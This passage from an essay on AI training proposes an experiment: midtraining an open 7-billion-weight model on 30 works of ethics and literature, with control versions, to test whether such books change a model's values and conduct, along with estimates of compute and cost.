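On a test with 5,000 questions, 0.06 per cent is three questions. If only three questions are about promises, *Unwitnessed Promises* could change a model's answers to all of them and barely affect the total score. If none are, the measured effect will be zero even if the model now gives every museum different advice. Jia and Nagaraj detected an effect from ordinary books, but they tested models on passages from those books.

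### How to test books about values

These studies measure skill and knowledge. None of the experiments described so far gave extra weight to existing works of ethics, religion or literature and then tested a model's values or conduct. The plan to train models on several hundred great works depends on the result of such a test.

Researchers could get it by midtraining a fully open model on 30 well-known works that tend to give the same answers to a few practical questions, such as whether a duty still holds when nobody can check. The several hundred works in the plan disagree too much to be a good first choice.

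The works total 3.9 million tokens at the usual length, so 20 passes take up 78 million. The researchers would train five versions of the model on 100 billion tokens each, changing only how they fill those 78 million tokens:

| Version | Text that fills the 78 million tokens |
|---|---|
| No extra weight | Ordinary web pages |
| Copies | 20 passes over the 30 works |
| Commentary | Human writing about the works, without extra copies |
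| Both | 10 passes over the works and half as much commentary |
| Other books | 20 passes over 30 books on unrelated subjects |

The commentary would come to about 2,000 essays of 1,000 words for each work, which should be possible for famous ones. The base model's training data will already include some of these books, but this is acceptable because the experiment measures the effect of adding extra weight. The last version controls for the style of long, careful prose.

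Twenty passes should be enough for the model to retain a good deal, since the rough estimate from the biographies is that a 7-billion-weight model needs about five exposures to each detail in a run this long. Raising the books' share to 1 per cent would take about 256 passes, which would make it harder to tell whether the ideas had changed the model or repetition had damaged it.

The researchers would test each version for recitation, recall, use, belief and conduct. They could use the same kinds of tests as for *Unwitnessed Promises*, including the museum memo and the 200 invoices.

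All five versions need these tests before and after full post-training. A base model can't carry out the invoice task, so the first round would come after training on a small set of ordinary conversations, as in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. For the second round, the researchers would make two copies of each version. They would give the first copy post-training that doesn't touch on promises, and the second copy post-training that includes conversations presenting both sides of moral disputes. If the books' influence survives only in the first copy, the conversations about moral disputes probably overrode it in the second.

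To allow for chance, each version needs at least three runs with the data in different orders. At the training speed and price given in *Olmo 3*, training a 7-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens would take about 3,600 processor-hours and cost about $7,200. Fifteen runs would cost about $108,000 before post-training and testing, a modest sum by the standards of the field.

The results would support the great-works plan only if the version trained on the works opened more invoices than the version trained on unrelated books, and still did so after post-training. Better recitation or better memos would not be enough.
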